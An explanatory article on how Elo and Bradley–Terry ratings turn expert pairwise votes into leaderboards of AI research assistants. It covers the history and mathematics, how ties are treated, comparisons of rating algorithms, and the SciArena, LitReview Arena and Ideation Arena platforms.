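# Elo ratings of AI research assistants from expert pairwise comparisons, and what they measure

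## What is being compared, and what the rating is taken to show

The Elo rating of an AI research assistant is a single number that sums up how often researchers have preferred its answers to those of rival systems. A research assistant is any AI system that people use for research work, such as finding and summarising literature, proposing ideas, or planning or running studies. A platform collects thousands of votes. For each, a researcher reads two answers to the same question, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores on a common scale, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one system to the other.

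SciArena was a voting platform that opened to the public in July 2025 and closed a year later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, give an example of a question people asked there: what stands in the way of characterising large RNA molecules for use in therapies? Software searched a large corpus of papers for the thirty passages most relevant to the question. The platform then drew two language models at random from a pool of several dozen and gave both the question and the same thirty passages. Each model wrote a long answer with citations. The researcher who had asked the question saw the answers side by side in plain text, with the models' names hidden until after the vote. The researcher could vote for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both bad", meaning that neither answer was acceptable. These rules appear in Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), the announcement by the Allen Institute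 for AI (Ai2) that later became the project's closing record.

Each such judgment is called a pairwise comparison, or a battle on some platforms. The person who votes is a rater, and an expert rater has research training in or near the topic. Of the 20,832 votes that Zhao and colleagues report for SciArena, 9,107 favored A, 9,392 favored B, 1,746 were ties, and 587 rated both as bad. Raters therefore chose a winner in about 89% of votes.

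A vote records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much or why, and the preferred answer may still be mediocre. "Both bad" is the only option that expresses an absolute judgment, and most platforms count it as a tie when they compute the ratings. What the vote compares depends on the set-up. On SciArena, both models work from the same passages, so the rater judges how each model used them, and a model's own skill at searching hardly affects the vote.

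### Why raters compare instead of grading

The usual way to test a language model is to give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. The RNA question has no answer key, because two good specialists would write different answers and neither could serve as the reference for marking the other. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the best-known voting platform for language models, notes that a definitive ground truth can be unattainable for many complex tasks. For literature reviews, the problem is more than missing data. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the way a review divides up its field is itself an argument about what the field is, so overlap with another review is a poor test of it.

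That leaves human judgment, which could be collected as marks out of ten or as comparisons. Food scientists tried scoring long ago and ran into problems, which the statistician Ralph Bradley described in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). Some members of a tasting panel spread their scores over the whole scale, others use only part of it, and two tasters with the same spread can still differ in their averages. A sample's score also depends on which other samples are tasted with it. Bradley quotes two researchers who repeatedly saw a wide gap between two samples shrink when a third, better sample was added, and who called the scoring scale a "rubber yardstick". Their remedy was to give the taster several fixed standards at known points on the scale.

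Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem, because a harsh marker and a generous one can disagree about every score and still agree that A is better than B. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise voting because it is hard to get a large and varied crowd of users to apply the same grading rubric. For LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues state in passing that relative judgments are "easier to make consistently than absolute scores". They treat this as generally accepted and report no experiment comparing the two methods. The claim is plausible, and Bradley's tasters give it some support. But Bradley made a more conditional claim, that ranking makes sense when differences are small and hard to detect, because a numerical scale then suggests a precision that the judge doesn't have. When judges can give meaningful quantities, ranking discards the size of the difference.

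The ratings also omit the absolute level of quality. Adding the same number of points to every system's rating would change none of the predictions, so the scale's zero is arbitrary and a rating alone cannot show whether the top system is any good. A platform can partly fix this by including a known standard in the comparisons, much as the food scientists did with their fixed samples. LitReview Arena, for example, includes drafts by human authors alongside those of the AI systems.

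### From handwriting and pork to language models

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to build a scale from comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the observation that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different days may change their mind about which is better. This happens more often when the specimens are close in quality, so the proportion of times one is judged better than the other can serve as a measure of the distance between them.

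*The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, published the same year, applied the method to the seriousness of crimes, which has no physical measure. Thurstone paired nineteen offences in all 171 possible ways and had 266 students underline the worse crime in each pair. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C, then A must lie much further from B than B does from C. Thurstone used this reasoning across all the pairs to place each offence on a line, with vagrancy, the least serious, as an arbitrary zero. The line fitted the judgments quite well. For example, the positions of seduction and forgery implied that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% had done so. Years later, introducing these papers in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of such a scale "frankly subjective" but stressed that the scale can still be checked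 for internal consistency.

At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo was working on how to rank chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player one unknown strength and derived the chance of winning any game from the strengths of the two players. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, a short history of Zermelo's paper, the field then saw little work for about 25 years. In 1952 Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model, which now carries their names. Bradley had come to it through taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) described the method as a way to design comparative experiments when "no natural measuring scale is available". Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list applications to wine, fonts, universities, journal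 citations and the assessment of pupils' work.

Elo ratings are named after Arpad Elo, a physics teacher and strong chess player in Milwaukee. The World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo* recounts that he thought the American rating system of the 1950s arbitrary and designed a more mathematical one. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the world federation, FIDE, in 1970. The system is based on Zermelo's model, which Elo simplified so that officials could keep up with large numbers of players whose strength was changing. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* gives the rule of thumb that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points against them.

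Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego applied the method to language models with Chatbot Arena, which began collecting votes in April 2023. Anyone could type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. It first published Elo scores, then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, that gives better statistical estimates. SciArena and similar platforms still use the name "Elo ratings", but what they publish are mostly Bradley–Terry estimates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistics, treats the model as the standard baseline for ranking language models.

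An open crowd can reasonably judge answers to everyday questions but may not be qualified to judge answers about RNA chemistry. Platforms therefore began to choose their raters in 2025. SciArena collected its first votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. LitReview Arena went further in 2026 by assigning each topic to raters who had experience writing AI papers and knew that area.

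### Reliability and validity

Elo ratings can be judged on two properties from measurement theory, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that reads 71 kilograms three times in a row is reliable. If the scale is properly set, the reading is also a valid measure of weight, but it is a poor measure of fitness however many times it is repeated.

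A rating is reliable if a fresh batch of votes would put the systems in about the same order. Its validity depends on what the scores are taken to show. The same scores may be a valid guide to which answers these raters liked but a weak guide to which system will help a laboratory get its results right. Collecting more votes shrinks the error bars and makes the rating more reliable, but it doesn't make the rating more valid, because each new vote still records only which answer a rater preferred.

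The requirements for Bradley's taste panels depended on the task. A panel could be small if its task was to detect differences, but each judge had to show that they could repeat a judgment. To predict what shoppers would like, a panel had to be representative of those shoppers, and the skill of individual tasters mattered much less.

### Four inferences behind "the best research assistant"

OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, finished top of SciArena's final leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Ai2 correctly reports this as a fact about the leaderboard. Concluding that o3 was the best research assistant on the list takes four inferences, because a vote for an answer is not a piece of successful research. The corresponding step in chess is short, because strength at chess consists of winning games. Someone can accept the earlier inferences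 about o3 and still reject a later one.

1. From votes to a score. In January 2026 o3 stood at 1151, from 1,076 comparisons, and Claude 4.1 Opus at 1126, from 341. On the usual scale a 25-point lead means that raters should prefer o3 about 54% of the time. The inference is that one number per system sums up the votes fairly, and that the gap is more than luck. A score isn't a plain record of head-to-head results, since it also draws on every system's contests with third parties. Thurstone's crimes show how the two can part. When the students compared homicide directly with rape, 56% called homicide worse, yet the finished scale put rape on top, because of how each had fared against the other offences. Thurstone allowed that this might be mere noise.

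2. From the score to the preferences of researchers at large. The votes come from particular people with particular questions, and the reader assumes that other researchers, asking about their own work, would vote in much the same way. An early example from Bradley and Terry shows what an average can hide. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet once in ten chances, the second judge seven times in ten. The pooled figures made the three diets look roughly alike, and as Bradley notes, the real finding was that the judges disagreed.

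3. From preference to quality. Here the reader takes it that the answers researchers prefer are the better answers: more accurate, more complete, faithful to the papers they cite. A rater can prefer an answer without having opened the citation that contradicts it. Thurstone was careful on exactly this point and measured only the seriousness of crimes "as judged", adding that by objective standards the students' ordering might be quite wrong.

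4. From the quality of an answer to its usefulness in research. The researcher with the RNA question still has to decide which obstacle to work on, design a study, run it and check the result. The inference is that the system with the better answer to the opening question also does more for the work that follows. LitReview Arena's raters come nearest to addressing this in their vote on "overall utility", where they say which of two drafts they would rather have as a starting point. That vote is a forecast, which the rater makes before doing any of the research.

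## How votes become a rating: the Elo and Bradley–Terry models

Platforms turn votes into scores in two main ways. Elo's method goes through the votes one at a time and adjusts the ratings of the two assistants compared after each vote. The Bradley–Terry method finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. Both use the same curve to turn the difference between two scores into a chance of winning, which is why scores from either method are called "Elo ratings".

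### The Elo update

Suppose systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B. Elo's formula gives A's expected score in a vote between them:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score is the chance that A wins, counting a tie as half a win. Two systems with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−1), and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a point, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

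After the vote, A's rating moves towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 if A won, 0 if A lost and 0.5 if they tied. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K sets how far one vote can move a rating. Haak and Schaer (2025) started every item at 1500 and set K to 32, both common choices, in simulations for *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, a study of biased news texts. With K at 32, a favourite 400 points ahead gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

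The order of the votes affects the ratings. If systems A and B both start at 1500 and A wins the first vote, the ratings go to 1516 and 1484. A is now the slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses the second vote and ends at about 1498.5. If A loses first and then wins, it ends at about 1501.5. Each system has one win in both cases, but the one that won last is rated about three points higher. That gap is small, but after the first vote it was 32 points, more than the 25 that separated o3 from Claude 4.1 Opus on SciArena.

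Giving recent results more weight suits chess, where players' strength changes and officials need a quick calculation. Chiang and colleagues dropped the method in December 2023, explaining that neither reason applied to Chatbot Arena, which has every vote on file and mostly rates fixed versions of models whose ability doesn't change. Before the switch, they had tried to find a good value for K, and had then used the ratings from 1,000 random orderings of the votes.

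Because they assumed fixed ability, they also had a reason to stop pooling votes for different versions of one product. When they rated the two versions of GPT-4 separately, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. They noted that a change in voters or opponents could also explain the gap.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive strength, written π, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

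P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A system with twice its opponent's strength therefore wins two votes in three. If β is the natural logarithm of π, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A)), which is Elo's formula in different units.

Under this model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A must beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this rule alone is enough to derive the model. Other curves are possible, such as the one based on the normal distribution in Thurstone's method, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted results are usually very similar.

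To fit the model, one asks how probable the actual votes would have been under a given set of strengths. That probability, the likelihood, is a product over all pairs of systems i and j:

L = ∏ P(i beats j)^(w_ij) × P(j beats i)^(w_ji)

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j. The fitted strengths are the values that maximize L. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

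In practice this is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Zhao and colleagues set it up for SciArena with one row of data per vote and one column per model. The model that appeared first gets a 1 in its column, the second gets a −1, and the rest get 0. The outcome is 1 if the first model won. The fitted coefficient for each model's column is its β value. Other columns can easily be added, for example for the length of the answers.

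The β values are small numbers, so platforms convert them to the chess scale:

rating = anchor + (400 / ln 10) × β

The multiplier is about 173.7, and the anchor is any convenient number, often 1000.

### A worked example with three systems

Suppose raters compare three systems, A, B and C, and cast ten votes on each pair. A beats B in 7 votes, B beats C in 7, and A beats C in 8. A then has 15 wins from 20 votes, B has 10 and C has 5.

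Haak and Schaer give an iterative method for finding the strengths. Each pass calculates a system's new strength by dividing its number of wins by a sum over its opponents. For each opponent, the sum includes the number of votes between the two systems divided by the total of their current strengths. If all three systems start at 1, the first pass gives A 15/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, B 1 and C 0.5. Further passes, rescaled so that the three strengths multiply to 1, settle at 2.13, 1 and 0.47. The natural logarithms of these strengths are 0.756, 0 and −0.756. Multiplying by 173.7 and adding 1000 gives ratings of about 1131, 1000 and 869. These strengths make the thirty votes about 35 times as probable as equal strengths would.

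| Pair | Actual wins for the first system, out of 10 | Wins the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 6.8 |
| B against C | 7 | 6.8 |
| A against C | 8 | 8.2 |

The model's prediction is slightly off for every pair, because A beating B 7 to 3 and B beating C 7 to 3 would imply that A beats C 84% of the time, and the raters preferred A only 80% of the time. But the model matches the total wins exactly, predicting 6.8 + 8.2 = 15 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C. The totals match in every Bradley–Terry fit because, at the best-fitting strengths, a small change in A's rating can't improve the likelihood. The effect of such a change is proportional to A's actual wins minus its predicted wins, so that difference must be zero.

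So once the number of votes for each pair is fixed, the ratings depend only on each system's total wins. Suppose A had won all ten votes against B, B had won all ten against C, and A and C had split theirs five to five. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, and the ratings would still be 1131, 1000 and 869. Someone reading those ratings would expect A to beat C about eight times in ten, but A won only five of their ten votes.

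Ratings also depend on indirect evidence. Without the votes between A and C, the fit would put A 147 points above B and B 147 above C. The ten votes between A and C were slightly closer than those gaps predict, so including them reduces both gaps to 131 points, even though the votes between A and B are unchanged.

In this example, counting wins would have put the systems in the same order. The model becomes useful when some systems have faced harder opponents than others, because it predicts fewer wins against strong opponents. On Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues also give more weight to votes on pairs the platform rarely draws, so that frequent pairs don't dominate. The fit then matches each system's expected and actual wins as weighted totals.

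A finite fit doesn't always exist. If a system has won every vote, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated strength rises, so the best estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite fit to exist, which dates from 1957. However one divides the systems into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Software often avoids the problem by adding a small correction that limits extreme scores.

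### What a gap in points means

The table applies the formula to some typical gaps.

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Each 200-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so a 200-point gap gives odds of 3.2 to 1 and a 400-point gap gives 10 to 1. The expected share doesn't rise by a constant amount or factor. The first 200 points raise it from 50% to 76%, and the next 200 raise it only to 91%.

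On the SciArena leaderboard of January 2026, o3 ranked first, 322 points above Llama 4 Scout in last place. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 86% for o3, so raters should still prefer Llama 4 Scout's answer about one time in seven. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5, in second and third place, were 4 points apart, which gives Claude 4.1 Opus an expected win rate of 50.6%.

### Why scores from two platforms don't compare

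The scale's zero is arbitrary, so the three systems in the example could just as well have ratings of 131, 0 and −131. Fitting the model therefore requires an extra rule to get a single set of numbers, such as making the β values add up to zero or fixing one system at a chosen value.

The choice affects how a rating moves over time. Suppose a platform keeps its average at 1000 and a fourth system joins the example, rated 200 points above A. Every existing rating then has to drop by about 83 points, so B goes from 1000 to 917 even though it performs the same against A and C. A platform that fixes one reference system's rating avoids this particular effect.

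Nearly equal scores on two platforms can therefore be a coincidence. *ProReviewer* (2026) rates systems that write peer reviews, on a scale anchored at 1000 where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Its own system, also called ProReviewer, scores 1127 for how actionable its reviews are. Claude 4.1 Opus scores 1126 for answering literature questions on SciArena. No rater has compared the two systems, and nothing connects the two scales.

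Giving a shared system the same score on two platforms sets a common anchor, but the gaps between systems can still differ in size. Suppose careful raters on one platform prefer A to C 80% of the time, a gap of 241 points. On another platform, half the votes come from similar raters and half from people who click at random. A's share falls to 65% and the gap to 108 points, although both platforms use the same two systems and the same questions. A small spread of scores can mean that the systems are similar or that the raters are inconsistent.

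### Ties and "both bad" votes

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, because one of the two systems has to win. The simplest fix is to count a tie as half a win for each, as Chiang and colleagues did when they moved Chatbot Arena to the model. On SciArena, Zhao and colleagues get the same effect by entering every vote twice, so that a vote with a winner becomes two wins for that system and a tie becomes one win for each. Doubling the data does not change the best-fitting scores.

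Counting ties as half wins pulls scores together. If raters who pick a winner choose A over C 80% of the time, but 30% of all votes are ties, A's share of wins drops to 71% and its lead falls from 241 points to 156. Half wins also change how to read the percentages in the table of gaps. About 11% of SciArena's votes were ties or "both bad". At that rate, a 25-point lead means raters pick the leader about 48% of the time, its rival about 41%, and neither about 11%.

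The order of the systems seems to depend much less on how ties are treated. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) fitted ratings to Chatbot Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Leaving out all ties gave ratings that correlated at 0.999 with their main ones.

Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. Fang and colleagues name two such versions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Davidson's adds one number, ν, for how readily raters call a tie. The probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are then proportional to π_A, π_B and ν√(π_A π_B). Ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal, so the model treats a tie as a sign that the systems are close.

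Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report evidence against that reading in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of battles were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. When they skipped the update after a draw, predictions improved by about 3% in relative terms for Elo and 1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

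In the largest set, with 106,000 votes, the gap between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to whether they drew. The type of question mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 questions that GPT-4.1 had graded for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. Tang and colleagues found no clear difference at most other levels, so question type explains only some of the draws. The problem is probably smaller in SciArena, because it has far fewer ties and working researchers are likely to ask few questions that easy.

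Treating "both bad" as a tie loses more important information, because the ratings then don't show whether the answers were any good. If each pair in the worked example received ten more votes, all of them ties between excellent answers, the ratings would be about 1060, 1000 and 940. They would be the same if all ten votes were "both bad" because the raters found both answers useless, although a researcher would want to use the systems only in the first case.

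Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that raters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of 2024's data as at the start. A rating that counts "both bad" as a tie would therefore show this rise only as slightly smaller gaps between models.

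The average rating of models in use across the platform rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, while the share of "both bad" votes hardly moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards rose along with the models. If so, the "both bad" share doesn't measure quality against a fixed standard either, and a platform that published it next to the ratings would also need to date the votes. The raw votes still record which comparisons were judged "both bad". Zhao and colleagues re-examined these cases in SciArena to look for weaknesses that several models share, and the LitReview Arena data keep "both bad" as a separate outcome.

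### How much the choice of algorithm matters

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares Elo and Bradley–Terry with two alternatives, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and moving uncertain ratings further. The Markov chain method models walkers who step from system to system, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen vote, and ranks systems by how often the walkers visit them.

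They ran all four on two sets of votes. The first came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 votes on 57 models. Some models had fewer than 1,000 votes and others more than 30,000. The second came from SLAM, a tool for comparing models on questions from a specific domain. It had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with between 501 and 529 for each model.

One test checked whether the final ranking kept the order of any three models where raters mostly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Another held back a quarter of the votes, predicted how many of them each model would win against each opponent, and measured the overlap between predicted and actual wins with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

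| Algorithm | Orders kept, Arena | Orders kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry kept the raters' order most often on both datasets, but its lead on SLAM was small. The four SLAM percentages all fit counts out of 120. If they are out of 120, Bradley–Terry kept the order in five more sets of three than Elo did. The methods predicted equally well on SLAM, where every model had about the same number of votes, and Elo predicted best on Arena, where the number of votes per model was uneven.

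Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because, of the methods they compared, its results were the most sensitive to settings. Even with 10,000 random orderings of the SLAM votes in each run, two Elo runs at K = 25 ranked a pair of models differently. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small, controlled comparisons and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

Elo's sensitivity to the order of the votes is a real weakness, but it is easy to overstate. If two models swap places when the votes are shuffled 10,000 times, they are probably almost level. Bradley–Terry would always rank them in the same order given the same votes, but that order would be no more reliable.

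Daynauth and colleagues' explanation for Bradley–Terry's weaker predictions is less convincing. They say the method overestimates dominant models, citing GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the votes used to fit it. It can be wrong about particular opponents, but it shouldn't predict too many wins overall unless the held-back votes had a very different mix of opponents. GPT-4 Turbo, which won about three-quarters of its votes, is also a poor example of the "rare events" problem they blame for the error.

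Elo did worse than other rating methods in two other tests. In Tang and colleagues' data, also from Chatbot Arena, Elo predicted individual votes worse than Glicko-2, TrueSkill (a rating system that Microsoft built for matching Xbox players) and online Bradley–Terry, by a median of 3.6 percentage points. Haak and Schaer simulated comparisons among 1,000 items with a known order, and Bradley–Terry recovered that order better than Elo in every set-up.

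*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows that most of the game records it examined violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions, but that Elo still often predicts results better than more complicated systems, particularly when each pair has met only a few times. This is partly because each Elo update is a small step towards a better Bradley–Terry fit, based on a single vote, with K as the size of the step. Such steps have a mathematical guarantee that holds even when the model is wrong. But the systems Elo outperformed were models with extra parameters, so the result supports simple models in general and gives little reason to prefer Elo to a full Bradley–Terry fit.

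A full Bradley–Terry fit is the better default for a platform that keeps all its votes and ranks models that don't change. In practice, the choice of algorithm makes a moderate difference. On the Arena data, the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings correlated at 0.94, while Bradley–Terry and Glicko correlated at only 0.81. On SLAM, where votes are spread evenly, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.99. The choice therefore matters most when some systems have far fewer votes than others, as new models on a leaderboard usually do. SciArena's leaderboard handles the worst cases by excluding models with fewer than 100 votes.

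## Three platforms on which researchers rate AI systems

SciArena, LitReview Arena and Ideation Arena all turn researchers' votes into Bradley–Terry ratings, but they test different research tasks. Systems on SciArena answer questions about the literature, those on LitReview Arena write a review of a whole topic, and those on Ideation Arena propose a new study. The organisers also held different things constant, and the main difference is whether each system searches for papers itself.

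All the models on these leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers in December 2026 use newer ones. The rankings show how some 2025 systems compared under particular rules, but they are a poor guide to which system to pick today.

### SciArena: answers to questions about the literature

In SciArena, the two competing models receive the same thirty passages and may cite nothing else. To find these passages, a language model turns the researcher's question into search queries, which run against an index of more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers. The search returns up to 40 passages and 20 abstracts, and a ranking program keeps the best thirty. After the models answer, another language model removes bold type and bullet points and moves citations to the ends of sentences, so that the two answers look alike.

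If the search misses an important paper, both models miss it. SciArena also leaves out deep-research systems, which are AI agents that search many sources by themselves and write a long cited report. In July 2025, Ai2 described this as a choice to compare standard models on equal terms. Zhao and colleagues say the systems were left out because they had daily usage caps and offered no way for SciArena's software to call them.

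Zhao and colleagues had four researchers spend an hour with each of several commercial products, including the deep-research systems from OpenAI and Google, and compare them with SciArena. The researchers found SciArena faster and about as good on well-defined questions. On exploratory questions, the longer deep-research reports sometimes held more useful information. Four people are too few to settle which is better, but the leaderboard may have omitted the best tool for open-ended questions.

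Most of the votes seem to have come from the 102 recruited researchers, who had cast more than 13,000, or about 130 each, by the time the site opened to the public. Zhao and colleagues count 20,832 votes by 11 January 2026, but Ai2's closing record lists 3,919 votes from 1,693 users by July 2026. Ai2 doesn't explain the difference. The smaller figure probably covers only public visitors, who would have cast about 2.3 votes each.

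By January the pool held 47 models, of which 38 had the hundred votes needed to appear on the leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 led with 1151, followed by Claude 4.1 Opus (1126), GPT-5 (1122), Gemini 3 Pro Preview (1086) and GPT-5.1 (1080). Rank was only weakly related to price. Claude 4.1 Opus cost about eight times as much to run as o3 and scored slightly lower. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored 1036 at about a thirty-fifth of o3's cost. With a 115-point gap between those two models, raters would be expected to prefer o3's answer about 66% of the time.

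Each model ran at a single setting. For example, o3 ran at medium reasoning effort, and the Claude models could use up to 2,048 tokens to think before they answered. A token is a short chunk of text, on average a little less than a word. A larger allowance might have changed some of the ratings.

When the site closed, o3 was in the lead, as it had been since June 2025, when the pool had 23 models. But the newer models' ratings were based on far fewer votes. In January, GPT-5.1 had 200 votes and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 215, compared with 1,076 for o3. Only the paper, code and data remain online.

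### LitReview Arena: reviews of a whole topic

LitReview Arena comes from a different group, based mainly in Beijing, and its first author is also named Zhao. To find topics that researchers care about, the group collected more than 3,000 survey papers on AI from 2022 to 2025, each with over fifty citations. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic phrase, and every system received the same one-line instruction to conduct a literature review on that topic.

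Deep-research systems could run their own searches, while plain language models answered without searching, and the systems were not given a shared set of papers. The vote therefore reflects the whole system, including how well it finds papers, which SciArena's design excludes from the comparison.

The organisers matched the 105 raters to topics through a questionnaire about their fields and publications. For each pair of drafts, a rater gave separate verdicts on literature coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research and overall utility as a starting point, and wrote down the reasons. Raters could follow up citations and search for papers while they judged.

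In one comparison, a rater judged two draft reviews of how to measure the accuracy of medical image analysis. The first draft covered more metrics and explained what a poor choice of metric could mean for patients, while the second covered fewer metrics but grouped them more clearly. The rater preferred the second draft on structure and the first on everything else, including overall utility. A platform that collected a single vote would have recorded only a win for the first draft.

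Raters preferred the human drafts to the AI systems' drafts. On overall utility, the AI systems won 208 (23.0%) of the 904 matches against human drafts in which the rater picked a winner. The human drafts also ranked first on each of the other four criteria. GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall, was 29 points behind them on support for claims, 180 on structure and 249 on research suggestions.

How much this shows about human and machine ability depends on the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues call them expert-written and treat them as an upper bound, but they don't describe who wrote them or how long the writers had. A polished survey by a team of specialists would be much harder to beat than a draft one researcher wrote in a week. The count also pools results from different systems, so it doesn't show how the best one did.

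The table shows the ratings for overall utility. Zhao and colleagues class the first four AI systems as agentic, meaning they search and revise in several steps before producing a draft.

| Entrant | Type | Overall utility | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | Human | 1669 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Agentic | 1449 | 38,000 |
| Sonar Deep Research | Agentic | 1286 | 322,000 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Agentic | 1117 | 70,000 |
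| OpenAI Deep Research | Agentic | 874 | 59,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain model | 1136 | 5,500 |
| Qwen3 235B | Plain model | 836 | 5,300 |
| Grok 4 | Plain model | 799 | 16,400 |
| GLM 4.6 | Plain model | 434 | 4,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain model | 400 | 8,600 |

These ratings don't fit the 23% win rate very well. On the usual scale, GPT-5.2's deficit of 220 points implies that it wins 22% of its matches against human drafts, and the other systems' ratings imply 10% or less. No mix of these systems would average 23%, although a Bradley–Terry fit should reproduce the total number of wins. The published ratings may stretch the gaps more than the usual scale does, or the fit may use a different set of votes. Either way, the plain count of wins is the safer figure to quote.

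Agentic systems averaged 1182 and plain models 721. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an advantage of "over 60%", apparently from dividing one average by the other. That percentage means little because the ratings have an arbitrary zero, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 27%. The difference of about 460 points is the meaningful figure, though the same doubt about the scale applies to it.

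The agentic systems used an average of 122,300 tokens per review, about fifteen times the plain models' 8,100. Sonar Deep Research accounts for much of that difference. The other three agentic systems used about seven times as many tokens as the plain models. Using more tokens did not reliably produce a better review. GPT-5.2 beat Sonar with about an eighth of the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5, a plain model, was rated above two of the deep-research systems.

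No underlying model appears both with and without its agentic tools, so some of the gap between the agentic products and the others may come from stronger models instead of from searching and revising. The averages support only the claim that the agentic products in this test mostly wrote reviews that raters preferred.

Two systems built specifically for this kind of work did better on a subset of the benchmark. Open Deep Research was 80 points behind the human drafts on overall utility and SurveyForge was 107 behind, while the average agentic system was 401 behind. The 23% figure therefore shouldn't stand for what all AI systems of that period could do with a literature review.

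### Ideation Arena: proposals for new research

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the method to rate systems on proposing research rather than summarising it. They selected published computer-science papers that introduced a new method. For each paper, they gave a system only the titles and abstracts of the works it cited, with instructions to find a gap in the existing work and propose a method to fill it. This puts the system in roughly the position the original authors were in before they had their idea.

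The final pool had 2,191 such reading lists. The 105 raters, all active computer scientists, had chosen their fields and named papers they had written or recently studied. Chen and colleagues used this information to find suitable source papers. Each source paper had to be less than about five years old and have at least ten citations and ten references.

Raters gave over 6,000 judgments, each covering novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would be more willing to invest time and resources in. Unlike in LitReview Arena, raters judged novelty without looking anything up, so a proposal that repeated an obscure existing paper could pass as new unless the rater knew that paper.

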